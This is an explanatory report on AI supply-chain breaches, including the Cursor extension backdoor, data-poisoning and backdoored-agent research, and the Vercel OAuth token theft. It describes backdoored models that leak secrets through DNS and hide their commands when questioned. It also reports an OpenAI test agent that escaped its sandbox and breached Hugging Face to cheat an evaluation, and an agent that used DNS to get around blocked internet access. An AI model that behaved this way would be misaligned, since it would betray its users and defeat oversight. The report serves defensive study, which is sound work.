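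The traces came from fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users, and the exposed credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of its customers. The leak could still be serious, because the attacker needed only a few credentials that gave access to something useful. Making the storage read-only did not protect the credentials, since anyone who could read them could use them.

The published accounts do not fully explain the third and fourth steps. A customer's API key would not normally give access to Cursor's own services. Some of the traces may have come from Cursor's developers using their own product, but the company is not reported to have said so. It is also unclear where the attacker found the publishing credential. Inc. Russia places it among the data exposed earlier in the attack, while Network Security Magazine describes it only as a stolen internal credential.

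Cursor could have interrupted this sequence even if Fireworks had been no more secure, by filtering recognisable API keys out of the traces before sharing them and deleting old traces once it no longer needed them for training. Replacing credentials regularly would also have helped, because a key from a 2025 trace was useful in October only if it had stayed valid for more than nine months.

According to Cursor, the attack did not affect the data of users who had Privacy Mode on. Unlike the privacy labels that failed in Dragos's experiment, this setting kept sessions out of the collection that the thief copied. It did not protect users from the tampered extension, which the marketplace could deliver regardless of their settings.

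### What the extension did and who received it

The extension lets a developer use Claude Code inside the editor. The attacker added code to the beginning of the extension's main file and left the rest looking normal. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), this code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, so the user did not have to click anything or start a conversation with Claude.

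The malware first tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the computer through SSH. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for logging in as the user. Because firewalls often block incoming connections, it also made the computer open a connection to the attacker's server, which the attacker could use to get back in. The malware retried this connection about once a minute and set itself to restart whenever the computer did.

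It also sent the attacker the computer's name, the username, the user's Git email address and other details, including the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or keys. It did not send the variables' values, but their names would show the attacker which computers held cloud credentials and were worth entering first.

The remote login failed on most machines. It works only if the computer's SSH service is running, and turning that on usually requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked. On Macs, a mistake in the code often made it skip this step. Phorion, the security company that analysed the extension, warned that the attacker could still get into a Mac if the user had already enabled remote login or did so later.

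Cursor's marketplace offered the altered versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, or about 11 hours. Cursor says that at most 5,000 users received the malware, but it has not said how many computers the attacker entered.

Phorion believed it had found the extension on Open VSX, the public collection that supplies extensions to Cursor and several other editors. Cursor later said that the attacker had changed only the copies in its own cache. Cursor is better placed to know, because an altered copy in the cache would appear to users to come from Open VSX. If Cursor is right, users of other editors were not exposed. Microsoft found no malicious copy in its own marketplace or on npm, and Anthropic told Microsoft that nobody had breached Anthropic's systems, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

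Cursor removed the extension, shut the marketplace while it checked the other extensions, and had the attacker's server taken offline. The malware had stored its startup scripts separately, so uninstalling the extension might leave them in place. Cursor provided clean-up programs and advised affected users to replace every credential on the computer, using a different machine they trusted.

In its first notice, on 30 October, Cursor described the malware and the number of users at risk. Business Standard's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026), which carries Reuters' report of that notice, does not mention Fireworks. Until readers learned of the connection two weeks later, the incident looked like an attack on a marketplace, and other Fireworks customers had less reason to check what their own keys could access.

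### One attacker or several

Fireworks has not said how it lost the internal credentials. TechRadar and Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* write that they belonged to an employee, but the bulletin, as others quote it, calls them only "internal Fireworks credentials". They could equally have belonged to a program. The difference matters for prevention because a company might protect an employee's login with a second check on their phone, but a program's key has to work without a person there to approve it. Fireworks says it has since replaced credentials and service accounts, removed unnecessary privileges and made it harder to create new credentials.

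Uber's loss came from the first event, because the attacker had read Uber's data more than two weeks before 23 October, when Inc. Russia's account starts. Notion's loss probably came from the second, given the reported link to the development machines and the date on which Fireworks notified Notion.

Cursor's loss could have come from either event. By 6 October the attacker was reading customers' environment variables, which contained the same sort of secret as the key Fireworks used to fetch Cursor's data. But Bloomberg, as relayed by UNN, reported that Fireworks was working with Cursor to deal with the consequences of the later attack. Cursor or Fireworks had three weeks to revoke the key before the false update appeared if the thief took it in the first event, or five days if the thief took it on 24 October.

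The same people may still have been behind both events. Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that wanted to sell access to AI models (LLMjacking). That motive fits the extension, which looked for the names of cloud keys, but not the theft of Uber's driver's licences, though a thief might have taken those because they were there. Marc David notes that none of the companies has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion led to all three losses.

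Other attackers were active at the time. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported security incidents between October and early November. It found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame one group. Two unrelated groups could therefore have reached Fireworks within three weeks of each other. Fireworks and Cursor could help show whether this happened by publishing when the attacker first used Cursor's key and whether the same servers appeared in both events.

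## Poisoned training data and altered model weights

The datasets and incomplete weights copied at Fireworks could reveal people's details and companies' methods, as could any training files taken from Mercor. Neither company has reported that an attacker changed anything, and copying data doesn't change how a model trained on the originals behaves. An intruder who can also write to a dataset can change what the next model learns from it, and one who can write to a finished model's weights can change its behavior without further training.

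The harm from altered data falls on the people who use the model, who may never have heard of the company that lost control of the data. The owner can undo an alteration, unlike a theft, by restoring the file from a clean copy, but only after someone notices the change. Any model already trained on the altered file may also need replacing.

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wishes. The developer would probably notice in testing if the poisoned model did its job badly, so an attacker would prefer a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant trains it on examples of office work, and an intruder adds examples in which the assistant sends the newest file on the drive to an outside address whenever a message mentions a tender. Tests using messages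 that don't mention a tender would not reveal the backdoor.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Language models first learn from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. An attacker can publish text on the web without breaking into anything. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the collection, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

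Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few hundred documents could be enough to poison a model. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

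The researchers measured how much less predictable a model's text became when they added the trigger. An increase of 50 means the writing is noticeably garbled. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The share was about 22 times higher for the smallest model, at 0.0035%, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text. If so, poisoning gets easier as training collections grow, because attackers have more places to plant documents but need hardly any more documents.

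The researchers chose to test gibberish output, a nearly harmless behaviour, because they could measure it during pretraining. Gibberish gives the attacker no data, and a user would notice it immediately. The researchers leave open whether teaching a model to find a private file and send it somewhere would take many more documents.

The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into a helpful assistant. In a related experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and more training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior. The study is strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, at least for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it is much weaker evidence that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial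 assistant.

Another of their experiments is closer to what an intruder with write access to a data supplier like Mercor might try. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, but added examples in which it complied if the request ended with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

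### Agents trained to leak

An attacker can also fine-tune an open model themselves and offer it for download as, say, a specialist in medical questions. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built models of this kind to test an attack they call Back-Reveal.

Researchers fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, to react to words from one of three subjects, which were livestreaming, caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and studying AI. For example, a question containing both "memory" and "care" could trigger the agent to look up what it had stored about the user, such as their name and location, and send this to the researchers' server inside what appeared to be a search request. The agent also answered the question. The researchers invented the users and ran everything in an isolated environment.

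For each model and subject, Zhang and Pei asked 1,000 questions with a trigger, and the agent tried to send out the stored data in 94% to 99% of cases. When they asked each model 5,000 general questions, backdoors with a one-word trigger activated by mistake on about 1% of them, and backdoors with triggers of two or more words on at most 0.3%. The models' scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%, so a customer comparing test scores would have no reason to suspect the backdoored models.

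Nobody has to deliver a trigger like this, because people who care for a relative with Alzheimer's will ask about memory care anyway. The gibberish backdoor activates only when someone enters a particular phrase. By choosing the subject, the attacker also chooses whose data to collect.

In the second part of the attack, the server answers the agent's false search with text meant to make the agent ask the user for more details. Zhang and Pei tested whether such text would rank among the top search results and then get past two products that screen retrieved text, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. Text with an explicit request for the details got through 40% of the time with NeMo Guardrails and 27% with LLM Guard. When they reworded the request as a statement of fact, for example that network performance varies by region, the rates rose to 87% and 81%.

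By one estimate, an attacker could collect about eight of ten personal details in five turns of conversation. The estimate comes from a calculation rather than real conversations, and it assumes that the user answers every question and stays on the subject. If the chance of that were only one in four at each turn, the attacker would get less than one detail on average.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes a model whose malicious behavior doesn't depend on the subject of the conversation. Haryati and Zychlinski, who work for JFrog, the maker of the software package repository Artifactory, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, for about three hours on one Apple computer. Whenever the resulting model had access to a shell at the start of a conversation, it read a secret from the environment variables, sent it out and then answered the user as usual. It behaved normally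 in a plain chat without tools, which is how many people would test a downloaded model.

Haryati and Zychlinski tested the altered model in nine conditions and with five ways of writing a tool request. It behaved as trained in all 45 combinations, which included giving no sign of the leak behavior when it had no shell and failing silently when it had no network. The original model never attempted the leak in 24 runs. System prompts that told the altered model not to run commands failed to stop it in all 20 runs. In ten conversations where the researchers asked what it had run, its answers never disclosed the commands.

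These perfect scores come from a narrow test with one small model, one fake secret and only a few opening messages. When the researchers used a tool-request format that was not in the training data, the model attempted the leak in only two of nine conditions. The experiment shows that weights can carry such a behaviour, but not how reliably it would work in software the attacker had never seen.

The secret left through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numeric addresses. If the nearest DNS server doesn't know a name, it forwards the query until it reaches the server responsible for that name. An attacker who owns a domain runs the server responsible for it, so they can receive data hidden in the names that a computer looks up. Many organisations that block an agent's other traffic still allow these lookups, because little software works without them. Haryati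 and Zychlinski put their model behind a firewall that blocked all other traffic, and the secret still got out when they used five of the six ways of writing tool requests.

### Why injection filters miss a backdoor, and what still works

Prompt-injection filters check text that comes from outside the model, so they can't detect an instruction that a backdoored model learned in training. For example, such a model might leak data while answering a question about memory care, even though neither the question nor the documents the agent retrieves contain anything malicious. Training a model to rank its instructions correctly doesn't help either, because the conversation contains no instruction to leak data.

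A backdoor in a model also changes how Meta's Agents Rule of Two applies. The rule permits an assistant that reads only Ruth's own files and can send messages, because it has just two of the three risky properties. If the assistant's model has a backdoor, those two are enough for a leak. To apply the rule safely, a developer would have to count a model of unknown origin as untrusted content.

Limits on outgoing connections still work, because the data has to leave the system regardless of why the model sent it. Haryati and Zychlinski repeated their firewall test with a DNS server that answered only for approved names. The model tried to leak the secret as before, but the server refused every lookup and the secret never reached the attacker. The server also logged the refused names, so a security team could have found them. This result suggests that an allowlist can contain the attack if it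 covers name lookups as well as web requests, although the paper describes a completely offline environment as the only reliable way to do so.

An AI agent can use the same route without an attacker. Haryati and Zychlinski cite an OpenAI agent with no backdoor that found its internet access blocked during training and used DNS to query an outside chatbot. OpenAI responded by restricting DNS lookups to an allowlist.

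Zhang and Pei recommend allowlists too, along with checking what each tool request contains and separating the tools that read a user's stored data from those that reach the network. They tested none of these measures. The separation should work against a backdoor for the same reason it worked against injection in Rahman and Kim's tests, where a model could not leak a secret it never received. CaMeL's interpreter should also help. If a backdoored planning model wrote a program that sends the salary file to a stranger, the interpreter would still check the recipient against the firm's rules.

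A monitor can also inspect each tool request before it runs. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a 2026 test on a different backdoored agent, where such a monitor caught every attempt and raised false alarms 1.73% of the time. But an attacker who knew about the monitor could train the model to write more ordinary-looking requests.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish models and datasets for others to download. An intruder who altered a popular model there could affect everyone who later installed it. In July 2026, intruders got into the company's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack carried out by AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind them.

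Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. According to OpenAI's technical report, it had been testing models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents were not supposed to have open internet access, but they got out through unknown flaws in OpenAI's copy of Artifactory.

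They then went looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), calls the whole intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". It went through four stages:

1. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that their accounts could publish to the site and shared the credentials with other agents.
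2. The next day an agent published a dataset that exploited a flaw in the way Hugging Face's servers processed it. The servers returned some of their own files, which contained the company's credentials.
3. Agents used another flaw of this kind to run commands, eventually on 41 of the servers that process datasets. From there they collected more credentials and gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines.
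4. They copied private data and four private code repositories.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached five customers' datasets, all with names and files that suggested a link to the test. The agents also reached an internal database and service credentials, so the intrusion extended beyond those datasets.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users run on the site). It also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. But OpenAI's report describes several things the agents changed, both at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own systems.

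| What the agents changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Public datasets on Hugging Face | They used one to pass commands to the compromised servers and collect the output |
| Groups of machines connected to Hugging Face's systems | They started new workloads, at least one with access to its host machine's files |
| A private Hugging Face code repository | They proposed a change and set off an automated workflow, but the change never became part of a release |
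| OpenAI's Artifactory cache | They stored their own software image under the name of a trusted one; OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it |

The first row shows a weakness in allowlists. An organisation that lets its agents download models will probably put Hugging Face on the list, and a backdoored model could then send data to a public dataset there. To prevent this, the list would have to allow downloads from the site but block uploads.

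The agents had little reason to alter a public model, because that would not have given them the answers. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". As with Cline, the damage was limited partly by what the intruder wanted. With the credentials of one of the 14 users, the agents could probably have changed that user's own models without any flaw in Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI's report does not establish that they could have changed any public model they chose.

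### How a repository can check for tampering

Hugging Face's disclosure does not explain how it looked for tampering. A repository normally has three kinds of evidence.

A hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one weight in a model changes the hash, and modern hash functions make it impractical to create a different file with the same hash. The repository can recalculate each file's hash and compare it with the one it recorded before the intrusion. It needs to keep those records where the intruder could not change them, since someone who can replace a model may also be able to replace the hash listed beside it.

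Many files will have changed because their owners updated them, so the repository needs logs that record which account made each change and when. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, which it analysed with the help of an AI model on its own machines. An intruder with administrator access may be able to edit logs, so a repository should send copies to a separate system as it writes them. If an intruder used a stolen credential, even a complete log would show an update by the owner's account, and only the owner could tell whether they had made it.

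A publisher can also sign a model with a private key stored outside the repository. An intruder who replaced the file in the repository could not then produce a valid signature for the replacement. A signature check would not have caught LiteLLM's malicious version 1.107.0, because the project's own release system signed it.

These checks protect users only if the software that downloads a file performs them. A program that requested the trusted image by name from OpenAI's Artifactory cache would have received the agents' version, while one that requested it by hash would have rejected that version.

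A finding of "no tampering" is strong if the file matches a hash recorded safely before the intrusion. If the file was updated during the intrusion, the finding is only as reliable as the logs and the owner's memory.

A matching hash does not mean the file was safe to begin with. If Zhang and Pei had published one of their models, it would have passed all of these checks, because nobody would have altered it after they uploaded it. So would a dataset that contained 250 poisoned documents from the start. Many models now come in a format called safetensors, which holds only numbers, so opening the file cannot run hidden code. Haryati and Zychlinski stress that this makes a model safe to load but not necessarily safe to use. They advise customers to find out who trained a model and to test it with its tools switched on, because their own backdoor appeared only then.

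### Whether a breach has led to a compromised model

No publicly known breach appears to have involved an intruder altering training data that then made a deployed model misbehave. The reports on Fireworks and Mercor describe copying, and in the three experiments the researchers themselves compromised the models.

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed evidence published up to 5 August 2026 and found no public record of an attack in which many agents carry the same hidden behaviour and a later message makes them all do damage at once. That doesn't rule out a simpler case with one poisoned dataset and one model. Matsuoka also warned against treating laboratory results on separate steps as though someone had already combined them in an attack.

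Poisoning is a slow way to steal data. The attacker has to change a dataset before a developer trains on it, and the change has to escape notice and survive later training. The finished model then has to reach customers who give it private data and a way to send it out. A planted email can achieve the same theft in a morning, which is a good reason to expect few poisoning cases. The lack of reports is weaker evidence, because the developer of a backdoored model might not notice anything wrong for years.

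A developer could make such a case provable by recording the hash of every dataset version and which version each model was trained on. If the supplier later reported a breach, the developer could find the altered documents and train two small models, one with them and one without. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that small models would pick up at least some backdoors from about as many documents as large ones, so this test could take fairly little compute.

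## Vercel and Context.ai: an employee's AI tool and the controls around it

In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, disclosed that an intruder had read settings its customers stored with it, including credentials. The intruder got in through Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee had connected to a work account. Nobody has reported that the intruder planted instructions for a model or that a model misbehaved.

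Security companies often blame breaches like this on poorly governed AI. In Vercel's case, poor governance could refer to several separate decisions about who could connect a tool, what the tool could access and how long it kept that access.

### What an OAuth grant gives a tool

OAuth is a standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without receiving the password. Suppose Ruth wants an AI tool to build a presentation from her files. The tool sends her to Google, which asks her to log in and lists the permissions the tool is requesting, such as reading her email or editing her documents. If she agrees, Google gives the tool an access token, which the tool stores and sends back to Google whenever it needs her data.

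A thief who copies the token generally gets the same access as the tool. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) points out that the thief does not need the password, and that changing it may not stop them. A second login check on Ruth's phone doesn't stop the thief either, because she passed it when she granted the permissions. The access lasts until the token expires or someone revokes it.

Context.ai's Office Suite, launched in June 2025, relied on grants like this. Its AI agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could let them act in other applications.

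### From a game download to customers' settings

Vercel (2026) and Context.ai (*Security Update*, 2026) agree on most of what happened. Hudson Rock, which also analysed the LiteLLM archive, reported the earliest step.

1. In February 2026 a program called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer and copied the company's credentials. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox, a common source of this malware, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*.
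2. In March an attacker got into Context.ai's systems on Amazon's cloud and probably copied some users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai noticed the intrusion, hired investigators and shut the Office Suite down, but did not discover the token theft.
3. The attacker used one token to take over the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, which holds work email, files and calendars. That gave them access to the employee's account at Vercel.
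4. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value back later. The attacker read variables that customers had not marked.

Hudson Rock's records are good evidence of the infection, but its claim that the infection led to the March intrusion is an inference. Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. That step may not have required a software flaw, since someone who controls a person's email can often reset the person's other passwords.

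Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls this a double supply-chain attack because the attacker went through Context.ai to reach Vercel, then through Vercel to reach its customers, who may never have heard of Context.ai.

Vercel first reported that the attacker had compromised a "limited subset" of customers. It later found a few more, but has not published a total. Trend Micro initially described a much wider exposure lasting 22 months, then corrected this to about two months, limited to particular teams. With help from GitHub, Microsoft, npm and Socket, Vercel checked the software packages it publishes and found no tampering. Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters offered Vercel's data for sale, but the group denied involvement and nobody has verified the seller's claims.

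Accounts differ on whether the exposed variables were encrypted. Trend Micro lists them as unencrypted, but Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said Vercel encrypts every variable it stores, and Vercel is better placed to know. This encryption would protect the variables from someone who stole a disk, but not from an intruder using an account that could read them decrypted.

### Which controls were missing

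An inventory of connected tools would have shown Vercel that an outside product had access to an employee's work account. Google Workspace lets administrators list such products, so Vercel could have made an inventory without relying on employees to report what they used. An inventory does not block anything by itself, but it makes a compromised tool quicker to find. After the breach, Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that other organisations could look for it, and those with an up-to-date inventory could have done so in minutes.

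Requiring approval could have prevented the connection. According to Context.ai, Vercel was not a customer, and Vercel's settings appeared to let the employee grant broad permissions without anyone else's approval. Context.ai has a reason to shift some of the blame to Vercel, but the token did work in Vercel's Google Workspace. Administrators can block outside applications until someone has reviewed them. But if reviews take weeks, employees may try to get around them, as the employee in NordLayer's Confluence case did.

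The employee had also chosen "Allow All" permissions. A tool that makes presentations may need only the files its user selects, and Google offers a permission limited to those. An agent meant to act across several applications needs more, so narrower permissions would have disabled some of the product's features, but they would also have reduced what the thief could access.

An expiry date on the permission grant might have helped, depending on how the employee used the tool. The Office Suite was about nine months old when the attacker stole the tokens. If the employee had tried it once and forgotten it, a 30-day limit would probably have made the token useless by then. If they used it every week, they would have renewed the permission, and the attacker would still have found a working token.

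Vercel found the additional victims partly by searching its logs for reads of environment variables. The account was valid, as in the Uber theft, but Vercel could have used the same logs to trigger an alert when an employee's account read variables from an unusual number of customers.

A warning may also have come from outside. One Vercel customer reported that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, OpenAI told them that an API key had leaked. The customer said the key had only ever existed in Vercel. Trend Micro cautions that this is a single report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew of the breach, but still advises companies to treat such notices as urgent.

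Context.ai could have revoked all the Office Suite's tokens when it found the intrusion in March. It was closing the product, so this would have inconvenienced few people. The published dates are too vague to tell whether revoking the tokens then would have been in time. LiteLLM's failure to revoke its master key was a different mistake, because its developers already knew the key was exposed.

After the disclosure, Vercel's customers had to replace their own keys. Vercel warned them that deleting a project was not enough, because a stolen database password would still work. They would have had fewer keys to replace if Vercel had treated every variable as sensitive by default. Trend Micro argues that few people use a protection that they must turn on separately for each secret. Vercel now lists "stronger defaults" among its changes.

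The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 show why approval alone is not enough. Drift was an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. Attackers stole Drift's OAuth tokens from its maker, Salesloft, and used them over about ten days to copy Salesforce data. They searched the copied records for passwords and cloud keys that customers had sent to support staff. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations may have been affected. Many of these organisations had bought and connected Drift themselves, so an inventory would have listed it and a reviewer would probably have approved it. Narrower permissions, alerts on large downloads and keeping passwords out of support records would have done more to limit the loss.

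### What IBM's surveys can show

The usual evidence that poor governance leads to AI breaches comes from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* reports, for which the Ponemon Institute interviews organisations that have suffered a breach. The table combines figures from IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) and *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) with more detailed ones from Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026).

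| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations studied, all with a breach | 600 | 602 |
| Period of the breaches | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Reported a breach of an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Had no finished AI governance policy | 63% | 68% |
| Required strict approval of AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
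| Regularly checked for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |

In 2025 IBM concluded from its results that ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached. The 97% figure cannot establish this, because it covers only organisations whose AI systems had been breached. If 97% of all companies lacked AI access controls, the same share of victims would lack them even if the controls made no difference. If only half of similar companies without a breach lacked them, the 97% figure would be strong evidence that the controls help, or that companies with controls are safer for some other reason.

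The 2026 report allows a partial comparison between organisations that reported an AI breach and those that did not. Across the whole sample, 40%, or about 241 organisations, applied access controls to AI models and data. About 126 organisations reported an AI breach, and only about 10 of those (8%) had proper controls. If the two questions covered the same controls, about 231 of the other 476 organisations (49%) had them.

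This large gap is better evidence than the 97%, but it does not prove causation. The questions may not have matched. A company that has just had an AI breach is also more likely to decide that its controls were not "proper", and companies with access controls may have larger security teams or use less AI. The comparison also includes only companies that had suffered some kind of breach. IBM could improve the evidence by asking the same questions of similar companies with no breach, and by asking which controls each company had before the incident.

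The sample also limits how far the figures apply to companies in general. Emerging Europe notes that Ponemon did not choose the organisations at random, that they reported their own failures, and that the sample probably favours companies with better security programmes. Ponemon studies different organisations each year, so the rise from 13% to 21% may not mean that the risk grew by that much. IBM also sells access-control products.

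The survey's categories don't fit the Vercel breach well. According to AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity*, the 13% in 2025 covered only AI that the organisation had approved. IBM counts unapproved tools separately as "shadow AI", and their share rose from 20% in 2025 to 43% in 2026. Vercel has not said whether the Office Suite was approved. The AI access controls in the survey include two-factor authentication, which a stolen OAuth token can bypass. A company could therefore have told IBM that it had these controls and still suffered the same attack.

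IBM's figures on causes are closer to what happened at Vercel. In *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the most common causes of AI breaches were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (also 27%). Prompt injection breaches were among the most expensive, averaging $5.89 million, but that average may rest on few cases, since only about 126 organisations had any AI breach.

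### When the attacker uses AI

IBM found that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", meaning that the attacker used AI, most often to imitate a real person's face or voice. This is different from a breach through an employee's AI tool, because the victim may have had no AI systems.

A case in Spain illustrates the difference. In September 2026 the country's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach carried out by an AI agent. The agent searched through generic files, logged in and then looked for weaknesses in the application by itself, according to Infobae's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026). It found one that let it change personal data and access invoices.

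This account comes from the victim's notification, which the agency was still reviewing. The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report* adds that the agency named neither the victim nor the language model. The agency stressed that an attacker's use of a model does not mean anyone had compromised the model or its supplier. A security executive quoted by Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, inferred that the attacker had got around an advanced model's safeguards. That is possible, but the attacker could also have used an open model without them.

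This agent got in through an ordinary login and an ordinary software flaw, so neither an inventory of AI tools nor a filter for planted instructions would have stopped it. At Vercel, by contrast, the attacker got in with a token that an AI company had stored, and in EchoLeak the assistant would have leaked the data.

A single breach can involve both kinds of AI risk. Rauch strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attack on Vercel, because the attacker moved quickly and knew the company's systems well. This is weak evidence, since an experienced attacker with prepared scripts could do the same. Even if he was right, the attacker would still have needed the token. The AEPD warned that an agent holding a token with excessive permissions can reach several services before anyone notices.

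### Duties under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whether or not AI is involved. The controller is the organisation that decides how and why to use the data, and a processor is a company that handles it on the controller's behalf. Both must protect the data with measures suited to the risk. A controller that learns of a breach has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must tell them too. A processor that learns of a breach must inform the controller without undue delay.

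Suppose an online shop kept its database password in a Vercel variable not marked as sensitive. The shop would be the controller of the addresses in that database, and Vercel would probably be its processor. Trend Micro asks when Vercel's own 72-hour notification period began, but in this case Vercel would have to warn the shop promptly, and the shop would then have to assess the breach and notify the regulator if necessary. A breach at one processor can put many controllers in this position at once, as AEPD's *Marzo 2026 Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) observed of breaches reported to the agency that spring.

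These deadlines do not help until someone notices a theft, and Context.ai learned of the stolen tokens only in April, through information from Vercel and further checks of its own.

The GDPR also requires a controller to have a contract with each processor that sets out how the processor will protect the data. An employee who connects a consumer product to a work account may skip this step. Context.ai did not consider Vercel a customer, so the two companies probably had no such contract. Vercel would have needed one if the tool handled personal data on Vercel's behalf. Failing to revoke access properly can also become a legal problem, since the AEPD's *Enero 2026 Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) treats former employees' credentials that still work as a critical risk.

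The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to protect them against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model fail. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to Emerging Europe, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to protect those models and the machines that hold them.

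None of this would have had much effect on the Office Suite. A tool for making presentations is not normally high-risk, and Context.ai's stored tokens were not part of a model. A recruitment tool that followed instructions hidden in a CV, as in David C's example, would probably come under the postponed duties.

### OWASP's lists and public vulnerability records

Organisations can also use voluntary guidance from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software security risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, supply-chain weaknesses, and poisoned data and models. The list also includes "excessive agency", which means an application has more permissions or freedom to act than it needs. In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list for agents, which covers the misuse of an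 agent's identity and privileges.

No law requires a company to follow these lists, though a customer can make them part of a contract. The lists are useful as checklists, but their rankings do not measure how often each risk leads to a breach. Prompt injection comes first on OWASP's list but was not among the most common causes in IBM's survey.

The number of entries in the public CVE catalogue does not show how common injection flaws are either. The catalogue developed around software that customers install, and they use its entries to find out which versions to replace. A supplier that fixes an assistant on its own servers may therefore not publish an entry. Researchers have reported that this happens with injection flaws, but it doesn't always happen. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would publish entries for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to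 act, and both EchoLeak and SearchLeak have entries.

The number of entries therefore depends partly on each supplier's policy. A supplier with no entries may have had no such flaws, or may have fixed several without publishing them. A customer choosing an assistant could ask the supplier for a dated list of the injection flaws it has fixed, including those without a CVE number.

Even a complete catalogue of software flaws would leave out risks like the one at Vercel, where there may have been no flaw to list. As far as is publicly known, Google accepted a valid token, and Vercel's systems decrypted variables for an account that was allowed to read them.
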